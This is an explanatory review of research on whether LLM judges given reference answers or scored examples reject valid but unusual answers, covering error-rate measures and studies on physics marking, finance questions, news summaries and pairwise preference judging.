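# Do LLM judges penalize novel but valid answers when shown few reference examples?

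## What the judge is shown and how a novelty penalty is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads an answer, usually one written by another model, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, grade benchmarks and, increasingly, supply rewards in training, mainly because human graders are too expensive and too slow. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) describe using LLM judges as the standard practice for assessing what models write.

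People who set up a judge often include a reference answer or a few scored examples in its prompt. A reference answer is an answer to the same question that they consider correct or good. Scored examples are answers, usually to other questions, shown with the verdicts or marks they received. Including either can make verdicts much more accurate. But many tasks allow good answers that look nothing like the one in the prompt, and a judge that relies on the prompt could reject them.

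Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Earlier automatic grading mostly counted the words that an output shared with a reference text, so an answer lost points for using different wording. Zheng and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared its verdicts with about 3,000 votes from human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 did worse at judging maths. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it passed a wrong answer as correct 14 times. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then put its solution into the prompt as a reference, the count fell to 3. Adding examples of good judgments also made GPT-4 more consistent when the order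 of two answers was swapped.

### The forms of the prompt

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole operation as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the answer being judged, C is the context around it, and ⊕ joins the two into one prompt. P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over continuations, and the evaluation E comes from that distribution. Reference answers, scored examples and grading criteria are all part of C, and changing any of them can change the same model's verdict on the same x.

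Suppose a school wants its canteen to throw away less food, and a model proposes holding the long break before lunch, so that pupils sit down hungry. The simplest made-up prompt asks for a score and offers no other material. This is reference-free judging:

> The canteen wants to throw away less food. Rate this proposal from 1 to 10: "Hold the long break before lunch, so that pupils sit down hungry."

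A pairwise prompt asks for a choice between two answers:

> Which proposal would cut the canteen's food waste more? Reply A or B. A: "Hold the long break before lunch." B: "Put up posters about waste."

Either kind can carry a reference answer. Here the prompt asks for a simple yes or no:

> A good answer is: "Serve smaller portions and let pupils come back for seconds." With that in mind, is this proposal acceptable? "Hold the long break before lunch." Reply yes or no.

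Scored examples show the judge how somebody marked other work:

> An office wanted to use less paper. "Print on both sides" earned 8 out of 10. "Care more about trees" earned 2 out of 10. On the same scale, score this proposal for the canteen: "Hold the long break before lunch."

And a rubric is a written list of criteria or checkpoints:

> Reply yes or no to each point. Does the proposal name a change that the school can make? Does it give a reason why less food would end up in the bin?

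Rubrics can be very large. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and, by Pombal and colleagues' count, 48,562 distinct criteria. A rubric can also restrict which answers score well as much as a reference does. If its author had the smaller portions in mind and added the criterion "Does the proposal change the portion size?", the earlier break would fail that criterion however much food it saved.

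Designers combine these forms. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading framework that uses a rubric without references by default and can optionally include reference submissions and scored examples.

### Which answers are novel but valid

Psychologists usually define creativity as originality together with effectiveness. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to language models, treating a response as more original the farther it is from a set of reference responses. To measure this, they turn each text into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning and average the distances from the new response to every member of the set. They count a response as creative only if it is both original and effective, which excludes nonsense that is far from the set and polished restatements of common ideas.

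A novel but valid answer meets the task's requirements but differs in content, method or form from the material in the judge's prompt. The earlier break is novel beside a reference about portion sizes but would be ordinary beside one about timetables. Someone also has to decide how different an answer must be to count as "unlike" the reference, either by setting a distance cut-off or by having people sort the answers, and the result will vary somewhat with that choice.

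Validity needs a separate check because unusual answers are more often invalid. If 10 of 100 familiar answers and 40 of 100 unusual ones are invalid, a perfect judge rejects 10% of the familiar answers and 40% of the unusual ones. Comparing only those rates would suggest a 30-percentage-point bias against novelty, even though the judge made no mistakes.

The imagined numbers exaggerate the tendency, but it is real in at least some machine-written text. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 ratings from professional writers of expressions in short fiction. In passages by the open model OLMo-2, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by about 38% with each standard deviation toward rarer wording. The drop was smaller for an older OLMo model and absent in human prose. About 91% of ratings in the rarest quarter of expressions fell short of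 "creative", but only 8% of all ratings marked an expression as out of place, so most of the rare wording was probably unremarkable.

Experimenters may be unable to make text less predictable while holding its quality fixed. In a follow-up experiment in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to get less predictable stories from a small model called Zephyr without making them worse. The methods that lowered predictability also broke some of the stories, and no clean comparison met the quality floor they had set in advance.

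### Counting the errors

A judge can go wrong in two directions. A false rejection is a valid answer that the judge marks wrong or scores too low. A false acceptance is an invalid answer that it marks right or scores too high. The novelty penalty concerns false rejections only, and it compares two groups of valid answers. With k references or examples in the prompt,

D(k) = P(reject | valid, unlike the material) − P(reject | valid, like the material)

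Each P is the share of that group that the judge rejects. A positive D(k) alone doesn't show that the material caused the penalty, since a judge may be harder on unusual answers whatever its prompt contains. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did. The experimenter therefore runs the judge again on the same two groups of answers without the material to get D(0). The effect of the material is D(k) − D(0).

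Take 100 valid answers, 80 of which resemble the reference and 20 of which do not. The figures are invented:

| Prompt | Rejected among the 80 like it | Rejected among the 20 unlike it | Rejected overall | Penalty D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 6 (7.5%) | 4 (20%) | 10% | 12.5 points |
| One reference | 4 (5%) | 6 (30%) | 10% | 25 points |

Adding the reference leaves the overall false-rejection rate at 10% but doubles the novelty penalty, from 12.5 to 25 points. If the test set also includes 100 invalid answers and the judge correctly rejects 95 of them, its verdicts are correct 92.5% of the time. Most developers would be happy to publish that figure, even though the judge rejects three in ten of the valid answers that took another route.

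Real evaluations show the same kind of masking. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) graded 4,530 answers about solar-cell research whose correctness they could compute from a database. One of their judges, Claude Opus 5.5, was given retrieved passages but no answer key. It marked 20.8% of the answers correct, close to the true share of 20.4%, but it rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. The two kinds of error almost cancelled because there were far more wrong answers than correct ones.

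A judge's totals can also correlate highly with the true totals even when it makes one kind of error far more often than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5's totals for short science answers correlated at 0.921 with the true totals. Yet the judge credited 10.4% of the points that an answer had left out and missed only 0.1% of the points that were there. Zhu recommends reporting the two error rates separately, for each line of the checklist as well as overall. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for splitting the items into groups, because a single agreement figure combines items on which human raters agree with items on which they barely do. A novelty test needs to split answers by how closely they resemble the reference.

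D can rise even when no answer is worse off than before. This happens when a reference leads the judge to accept some familiar answers it would have rejected, but doesn't change its verdicts on unusual ones. Both rejection rates therefore need to be reported alongside D. Small groups also make these rates imprecise. If a judge rejects 6 of 20 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 52%. Valid but unusual answers are scarce almost by definition, so many experiments will have too few of them.

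### Four ways the material can act

Reference answers and scored examples can serve as a comparison target, a sample of what is acceptable, a set of labels or a score scale. One prompt may combine several of these roles, but each affects the error rates differently.

When the reference is a comparison target, the judge checks how well an answer matches it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tells the judge to decide "which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference", and reports better results with this explicit wording than with earlier, vaguer prompts. If similarity is the criterion, a valid answer that differs from the reference is at a disadvantage, and D should go up. Incomplete references make this worse. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that used references to grade answers to factual questions was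 too strict on 66 of 624 answers and too lenient on only 5, and most of the strict errors occurred where the list of references was incomplete.

The same text can instead serve as an example of an acceptable answer. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, gives its judge the reference as "a guide for what a high-quality response looks like" and adds that valid alternatives exist. *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law exams, tells the judge to give comparable points to defensible solutions that differ from the model solution if they fit the facts of the case and the student argues them properly. The risk with examples is that the judge infers too narrow a range of acceptable answers. Three sample answers about portion sizes, for instance, might suggest that every good answer concerns what is on the plate. If so, D should shrink as the samples become more varied.

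Labels act differently, because the judge may learn how often to accept from the label balance, which is the share of scored examples with accepting verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch even out the verdicts in their examples so that the judge does not infer a base rate. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human-rights violations, adding examples moved the judges' thresholds without uniformly improving their agreement with human labels. A stricter threshold raises false rejections among both familiar and unfamiliar answers, but it can still widen D if the unfamiliar answers were already closer to the threshold.

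Marked examples also set a score scale by showing what an 8 looks like. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave judges marked physics essays as anchors. The judges' average mark moved close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays still bore almost no relation to the human ranking.

### Absolute error and rank-order agreement

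That result depends on a distinction between two measures. Absolute error is the distance between the judge's mark and the human mark. Rank-order agreement is how far the judge puts answers in the same order of quality as human raters do, whatever the level of its marks. Spearman's correlation measures the order: 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate the difference with five essays that human markers gave 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A judge that returns those same marks in reverse matches the human average and spread exactly while ordering the work backwards. Two further invented judges fill out the picture:

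| Marks for the five essays | Average absolute error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human: 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | – | – |
| Reversing judge: 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | −1 |
| Harsh judge: 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Judge with a novelty penalty: 12, 14, 16, 18, 13 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The harsh judge has the largest error of the three but is the easiest to correct, because adding five marks to every score fixes it. Such mismatches are common. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that human and judge scores often keep the same relative order across quality measures while their absolute values differ. In the last row, the best essay is also the unconventional one, and the judge lowers its score by seven marks, which no uniform correction can fix. With only five essays, this error is visible in the correlation, but in a pool of 100, one such fall from first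 place to second-last would leave Spearman's correlation at 0.94.

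## A reference answer for questions with one correct answer

When a question has one correct answer, every valid answer reaches the same result as the reference. Valid answers can still differ from the reference in wording, rounding or method, so a judge could penalize novelty, but there is much less novelty to penalize than in answers to an open-ended question, such as how to cut a canteen's food waste.

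A judge without a reference has to work out the correct answer and then decide whether the answer it is grading matches. If it works out the wrong answer or skips that step, it can pass a wrong answer that is stated confidently and in the right units. A reference supplies the correct answer but often gives the judge little help in deciding what matches it. Suppose the answer key gives 9.4 yards and a student writes 9.361. Whether these count as the same answer depends on a tolerance that the key doesn't include, and a judge that requires an exact match to the key will mark the student wrong.

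### School physics with and without the solutions

Besides the essays, Yeadon and colleagues gave judges answers to 1,151 structured physics questions: 350 from GCSE papers (taken in England at about 16), 370 from A-level papers (taken at about 18), and 431 from university textbooks. Most questions were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers for an earlier project. Three human markers, who could see the reference answer, graded each answer, and the majority mark became the standard. All three agreed on 77% of the answers.

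GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 then each marked the same work without a solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. The researchers also averaged the five models' marks to get a "committee" mark. They expressed absolute error as a fraction of the marks available.

The committee's average error was 0.127 without a solution and 0.083 with the correct one. All five judges improved, although none got as close to the majority mark as a typical human marker, whose error was 0.051. False solutions raised the committee's error to 0.316.

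However, giving the judge the correct solution did not improve its grading of every kind of answer. Humans gave full marks to 652 of the 1,151 answers. A judge can err on those only by being too harsh, so its error on them measures how much credit correct answers lose.

| | No solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Committee error, all 1,151 answers | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| Committee error, 652 answers with full human marks | 0.079 | 0.084 |
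| Committee error, other 499 answers (calculated from the rows above) | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Answers with zero human marks that all five judges gave full marks | 13 | 2 |
| Answers with full human marks that all five judges gave zero | 9 | 12 |

Giving the judges the solution did not reduce their error on the fully correct answers. It cut their error on the other 499 by more than half, because it helped them spot what was wrong with those answers.

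The last two rows show mistakes that all five judges made. Without a solution, they all gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given zero, all to one-mark numerical problems. One problem asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5's answer was neatly presented and physically sensible, but it gave about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force of the water alone. The textbook's answer of 28 million includes the air pressing down on the water. With the solution in the prompt, there were only two such mistakes. In one, about the force on a cork in a jug of wine, GPT-3.5 used the wrong area but still got 5,882 newtons, close to the reference value of 5,760. The other answer vaguely described how to compare a hot water bottle with a heated seed pack fairly.

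Unanimous false rejections, by contrast, rose from 9 to 12 when the judges were given the solution. Yeadon and colleagues sort the nine that occurred without it into three groups. Some were estimates, such as how many books would fit in a library, where the humans accepted anything in a reasonable range. Some involved rounding. The 9.361 yards above is GPT-3.5's answer to how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field, and all five judges gave it zero. The rest were sound explanations of a physical process, organised differently from how a judge would have written them. In all three groups the physics was already right, so the solution added no information the judges needed. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it may have caused the extra rejections by giving the judges a stricter template.

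That is plausible, but the difference between 9 and 12 is only three answers out of 652. Even if the solution had no effect on rejections, chance would produce a shift of that size at least a quarter of the time, according to an exact test for paired verdicts, however many of the nine answers are also among the twelve. The fall from 13 to 2 is much firmer, since chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. The judges' marks also vary a little between runs. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3.2 five times on identical prompts, its mark changed at least once on 11% of the answers when the prompt had no solution and on 7% when it had one.

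The prompt with the solution also gave the judge different instructions. Only that prompt said to "be strict about what earns credit", which could cause extra rejections on its own. It also asked for credit where a student used an alternative method that was "clearly correct", which should prevent some rejections. The experiment can't separate the effects of these instructions from the effect of the solution.

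It probably also contains few unconventional answers. Yeadon and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's answers may be closer to what a language model expects than students' work would be, and treat their results as an upper limit on how well the judges would do in a real school. The human markers worked from the same reference answers as the judges, so if they rejected an unusual but correct answer, a judge that also rejected it counted as right. Nobody sorted the 652 correct answers by how closely they resembled the solution, so the novelty penalty can't be calculated. The experiment shows only that a correct solution removed many false acceptances and left false rejections about the same.

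### Questions the judge cannot answer

That trade-off is still worthwhile for most developers, especially when the questions are hard. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, which took about an hour per question and answer. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 responses from six models. Each response got three human verdicts on whether it was correct, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear verdict. They measured how well LLM judges agreed with the human verdicts on the rest using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

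Every judge in the study did better with a human-written reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, judged better with these references than the much larger GPT-4o did without them. The benefit was greatest on questions that the judge had answered incorrectly itself. A reference written by the judge can't replace a human-written one on those questions, because it will contain the same mistake. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, kappa was only 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong.

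The quality of the reference mattered far more than who wrote it. To compare several kinds, Krumdick and colleagues used the questions that GPT-4o could answer:

| Reference in the prompt | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by humans | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to contain an error | 0.21 |

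An irrelevant reference did no measurable harm, presumably because the judges could tell it was unrelated to the question. A reference with a subtle error was much worse than none, because judges given one rarely accepted a wrong response but rejected a large share of the correct ones. Such errors are easy to miss. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references that MT-Bench supplied for its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

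Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and where the researchers checked the changes against human annotations, the annotations generally supported the new decisions. Judges were also generous with scores in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), where 12 judges rated single responses without a reference and their scores clustered near the top of the scale.

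So a large number of reversed verdicts is not evidence of a novelty penalty, since most of them may be overdue corrections. But improvements like these are also weak evidence about how judges treat unusual answers, because the correct answers in such tests often look like the reference. In one question-answering test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the reference raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct answer simply repeated the reference. *No Free Labels* also told its experts to mark a response incorrect if its final answer disagreed with the reference, and to grade as if the reference were right even when they spotted a mistake in it. That makes sense for questions written to have one answer, but it also means that judges agree with the experts partly because both follow the reference.

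### When the reference is wrong

Judges can follow a key so closely that they mark down correct answers when the key is false. In the physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues made false solutions by having DeepSeek-V3.2 alter the correct ones while keeping the layout the same, for instance by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the judges' average errors rose to between 0.29 and 0.60, depending on the model. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the altered solution.

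The committee still ranked the answers fairly well. Its Spearman correlation with the human marks was 0.772 with the false solutions and 0.849 without them. The judges were not all misled by the same false solutions, so a correct answer could lose most of its marks and still rank above a wrong one.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report what at first seems to be the opposite result in *Judging Against the Reference*. They found that judges often disregard the reference when it conflicts with the answer they would otherwise accept. The researchers replaced the reference answers to short factual questions from four existing datasets with false ones. In a "random swap", the replacement was an answer of the same type from another question, so that the main enemy of Mowgli in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell, an American actor. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.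 Thirteen judges then graded two responses to each question, one giving the true answer and one giving the false reference answer.

Lee and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it follows the reference, whatever the reference contains. By that standard, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% with the true references to 49.8% after random swaps. Llama 3.3 70B went from 96.0% to 36.2%. But these totals combine two quite different verdicts, and only one of them is about rejecting correct answers. For the science questions, four of the judges split like this:

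| Judge | True answer rejected: random swap | True answer rejected: plausible swap | False answer accepted: random swap | False answer accepted: plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 93.7% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 63.5% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.1% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 97.3% |

GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time. GPT-4o accepted very few answers. It rejected most true answers because they contradicted the reference, and after random swaps it also rejected most false answers that matched the reference, apparently because its own knowledge conflicted with them. Those rejected false answers account for almost all of its low accuracy. It still rejected correct answers when the reference was false, much as the physics judges did, so the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest.

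Llama and Qwen did overrule false references to accept correct answers, and Qwen did so in about three-quarters of cases after random swaps. They did it less when the false reference was believable. The altered physics solutions were believable in the same way, since they kept the form of the original and changed a detail. A judge also has less basis for rejecting a false reference in physics. It may be able to name Mowgli's enemy immediately, but it probably has to calculate the force on the bottom of a particular swimming pool, and in the main experiment the judges gave a mark without writing out any working.

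Other results from Lee and colleagues support this account. The drop in accuracy was smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a judge is likely to have weaker beliefs. It almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o overrule a reference that confused annuities, which pay a steady income, with individual retirement accounts, which hold savings. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response, although its prompt said the reference was always right. No other judge in their experiments did this.

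Whether a judge should follow the reference depends on why the two disagree. If a fact has changed since the judge was trained, the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, which is one reason Lee and colleagues want judges to stick to the reference. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct answers. GPT-5, which has the best score of the four judges in the table, rejected more than nine in ten true answers when the reference was false.

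Changing the prompt affected this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, the drop in accuracy after random swaps on the science questions shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. The researchers read GPT-4o's responses in 50 cases where reasoning had turned a verdict that followed the reference into one that didn't. In all 50, GPT-4o had cited its own knowledge against the reference.

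This could help a correct answer that is graded against a false solution. Yeadon and colleagues tried the same instruction with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the physics questions, and its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. Its error with correct solutions also fell, from 0.112 to 0.066, so judging more independently didn't stop it from benefiting from a correct solution. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, a related model that reasons at length before every answer, did slightly worse than the original setup, with errors of 0.391 with false solutions and 0.125 with correct ones. Yeadon and colleagues think it may have spent its extra reasoning on comparing the answer with the solution in more detail instead of checking the physics.

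## A reference answer for tasks with many acceptable answers

Two good summaries of the same news article may have few facts in common, because each leaves out most of the article, whereas two correct answers to a physics problem must agree on the result. Suppose an article reports that a council will close a bridge for six weeks, that the repairs will cost £2 million and that buses will take another route. The reference summary mentions the closure and the cost, while a model's summary mentions the closure and the buses.

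A judge that sees only the reference can't tell whether the model took the bus detail from the article or made it up. It could still catch a claim that contradicts the reference, such as that the bridge would close for six months. But a detail's absence from the reference is only weak evidence that the detail is false, since most true details are absent too. A judge that treats absence as an error will penalise faithful summaries for selecting different facts.

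### News summaries

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) tests this on FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which human annotators labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. FRANK also has a human-written reference summary for every article. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the errors in 310 of the machine-written summaries, which contained 320 erroneous sentences and 312 correct ones. They gave it the summary alone, with the article, with the reference, or with both.

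They measured the judge's performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of erroneous sentences it flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone. A judge that flags every sentence scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

| Shown with the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
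| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% (calculated from the other two columns) | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without any other text, the judge flagged almost everything. With the article, it was much more selective but missed a few more errors. The reference alone was about as useful as no extra text, and the rise in false flags from 80% to 85% could be due to chance under the main scoring method.

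When the researchers gave the judge the reference along with the article (last row), it caught roughly 28 more erroneous sentences but wrongly flagged about 120 more correct ones. This happened even though the reference was a good summary and the judge could still check against the whole article. Two repeat runs of both reference conditions gave balanced accuracies within 0.01 of the originals.

The researchers think the judge makes the same mistake as in the bridge example, reporting a faithful sentence as unsupported because the reference doesn't cover it. They suggest that the judge relies on the reference even when it has the article because the reference is similar in length and form to the summary under review, so the two can be compared sentence by sentence. To use the article, the judge first has to find the relevant passage, which may not exist. The researchers stress that this is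 their interpretation and that they didn't measure it separately. They did find that the judge with both texts behaved more like the judge with only the reference. Its false-flag rate differed by 15 percentage points from that judge's rate and by 39 points from the rate of the judge with only the article.

Those figures would also fit a judge that consults both texts and requires support in each. The scoring method may also exaggerate how often the reference misled the judge. Gemini read every summary three times, and a sentence counted as flagged if any of the three readings flagged it. If the readings were independent, a false-flag rate of 33% per reading would produce the 70%, and 11% would produce the 31%. The readings surely weren't independent, so the true rates per reading are probably higher. Still, a judge that relies on the reference only some of the time could appear to rely on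 it nearly always.

Other experiments in the same paper support the idea that the judge treats missing support as an error. They used RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. With the full source, the judge made 3.36 false complaints per error-free answer. It made nearly three times as many when the researchers removed the three source sentences closest to each claim. In a separate run, false complaints rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no source to 20.9 with a source from an unrelated item. An irrelevant reference did no measurable harm in Krumdick and colleagues' finance and maths questions, perhaps because a judge can work out a calculation without it.

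Nobody sorted FRANK's correct sentences by whether the reference covered their content, so the experiment doesn't measure a novelty penalty in the sense of D. If the explanation is right, most of the 120 extra false flags should fall on sentences whose facts the reference omits. The existing data would be enough to check this.

The central result also comes from only one collection of summaries and one judge. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 elsewhere in the paper but didn't give them the reference summaries. A small language model matched the judge's complaints to errors, and no person checked the matches. The wording of the prompt matters too. The researchers kept it identical across conditions except for the block of supplied material, and they share the full prompts only on request. If the prompt presented the reference as a source, the judge may have been following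 its instructions when it flagged content missing from the reference.

False flags do more damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment, the researchers had two models revise 1,080 responses based on complaints from a judge that saw each response but not the instruction behind it. The instructions had requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that had been met. When the researchers asked for revisions without giving any complaints, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had no reference, so these numbers don't measure the harm from a novelty penalty. But a model that "corrects" a faithful sentence because the reference lacks it would lose good content in much the same way.

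### The judge's own answer as a reference

The single-answer test from the previous section used 500 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct answer and a made-up one. The reference raised the same judge's balanced accuracy to 0.919, compared with 0.852 when the judge saw a passage containing the relevant knowledge instead. Most of the difference came from accepting more correct answers. The judge wrongly flagged about 4% of correct answers with the reference and 15% with the passage, while it caught 88% of made-up answers with the reference and 85% with the passage. The researchers conclude that a reference helps when it specifies the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many acceptable outputs.

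In the HaluEval experiment, the researchers expected the judge to do worse if it saw an answer without the question. Instead, it flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which it then used as a reference. They can't be sure, because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

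In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge wrote its own reference answer before judging. It judged worse on questions it had answered wrongly, as Krumdick and colleagues also found. So a judge with no reference in its prompt may still penalise answers that differ from what it would have written, which is another reason to measure D(0).

### Choosing the better of two answers

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* seems to point the other way. It measured how often each of 11 open models, given two responses to the same instruction, preferred the one that human annotators had preferred. The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets and included chat, summarisation and rewriting. GPT-4o wrote the references for most of the tests. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order.

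Two prompts use the reference. Under RefEval, the judge decides which response follows the instruction better. It has to check facts against the reference, understand what makes the reference successful and compare how closely each response matches it. Under RefMatch, the similarity prompt quoted earlier, shared words don't count if a response fails to follow the instruction. Both prompts discourage content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output", which seems likely to make judges penalize novel answers.

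| Prompt | Average of 11 open judges | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% | 84.6% |

Both prompts made the open judges more accurate, even with a single reference and without voting over several references. Older prompts that included a reference but gave less guidance on how to use it reached only 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. RefEval helped on all five datasets. On the 411 pairs of summaries, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%, so references don't always make judges worse at assessing summaries.

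### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that choosing between two answers can hide a novelty penalty. Write the judge's score for an answer as

s = q − λd

where q is the answer's quality, d is its distance from the reference and λ is the strength of the penalty. The judge prefers answer a to answer b if

q_a − q_b > λ(d_a − d_b)

If both answers are equally far from the reference, the right-hand side is zero and the penalty doesn't affect the comparison, however large λ is. A judge that assesses one answer at a time rejects it if q − λd falls below a cut-off, so the full penalty λd affects the decision.

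In the school canteen example, smaller portions are again the reference. Suppose the earlier break deserves 8 out of 10 and the posters deserve 4, and the judge deducts 3 points from each because neither resembles the reference. The break still scores higher, by 5 to 1, but it would fail if the pass mark were 6. A comparison goes wrong only if the weaker answer is closer to the reference. For example, a mediocre proposal about portions that deserves 6 and loses no points would beat the break by 6 to 5.

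In another experiment in *References Improve LLM Alignment*, judges scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding the reference raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the open judges and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These gains may not weaken the explanation, because accuracy depended only on which response scored higher, so a deduction from both would still cancel out. There was also plenty of room to improve, since in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges' scores without a reference barely separated preferred responses from rejected ones.

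The choice of pairs may matter as much as the format. RefMatch prompts judges to choose the response more similar to the reference, and the open judges using it agreed with the human preference 77.7% of the time. In most of these pairs, the better response was probably also closer to the GPT-4o reference. The other 22.3% includes both judges' mistakes and pairs in which the better response was less like the reference. Only the latter pairs can reveal a novelty penalty. The LLMBar-Adversarial dataset pairs a good response with one that looks attractive but departs from the instruction. Being unlike the reference is usually a fault there, and RefEval raised accuracy on it from 67.8% to 74.9%.

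The researchers also left out some of the tasks on which good answers vary most. They dropped brainstorming and open questions from one dataset, taken from *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), partly because they considered these tasks subjective. *HREF* had included both tasks when comparing judges' choices with and without a human-written response in the prompt. The human annotators who supplied the preferences never saw that response. This avoids a problem with the single-answer experiments, in which the human graders worked from the same reference as the judge.

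| Task | Llama-3.1-70B, without → with | GPT-4 Turbo, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | 64.8% → 73.0% | 63.6% → 67.8% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% → 62.5% | 65.5% → 65.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% → 55.3% | 57.1% → 58.8% |
| Summarisation | 68.0% → 66.9% | 61.9% → 64.4% |
| Generation, such as poems | 64.1% → 70.3% | 63.9% → 63.1% |

The figures are rates of agreement with the annotators. For Llama, the human response raised agreement a lot on closed questions and lowered it slightly on brainstorming, open questions and summaries, as the FRANK result would suggest. But it also raised agreement on generation, which is also very open-ended, and GPT-4 Turbo's results don't show the same pattern. The tasks averaged about 160 pairs each, so a drop of three points is about five pairs. These results are compatible with a small penalty on open-ended tasks, but they don't establish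 one.

The gain in *References Improve LLM Alignment* depends partly on the strength of the judge. RefEval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and it made Qwen-2.5-14B slightly worse. GPT-4o gained less than a point from references it had written itself. A stronger model's answer probably gives a weak judge information it lacks, much as judges in the previous section gained most on questions they couldn't answer. With references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on four of the datasets was 83.4%, almost the same as the 83.2% without references.

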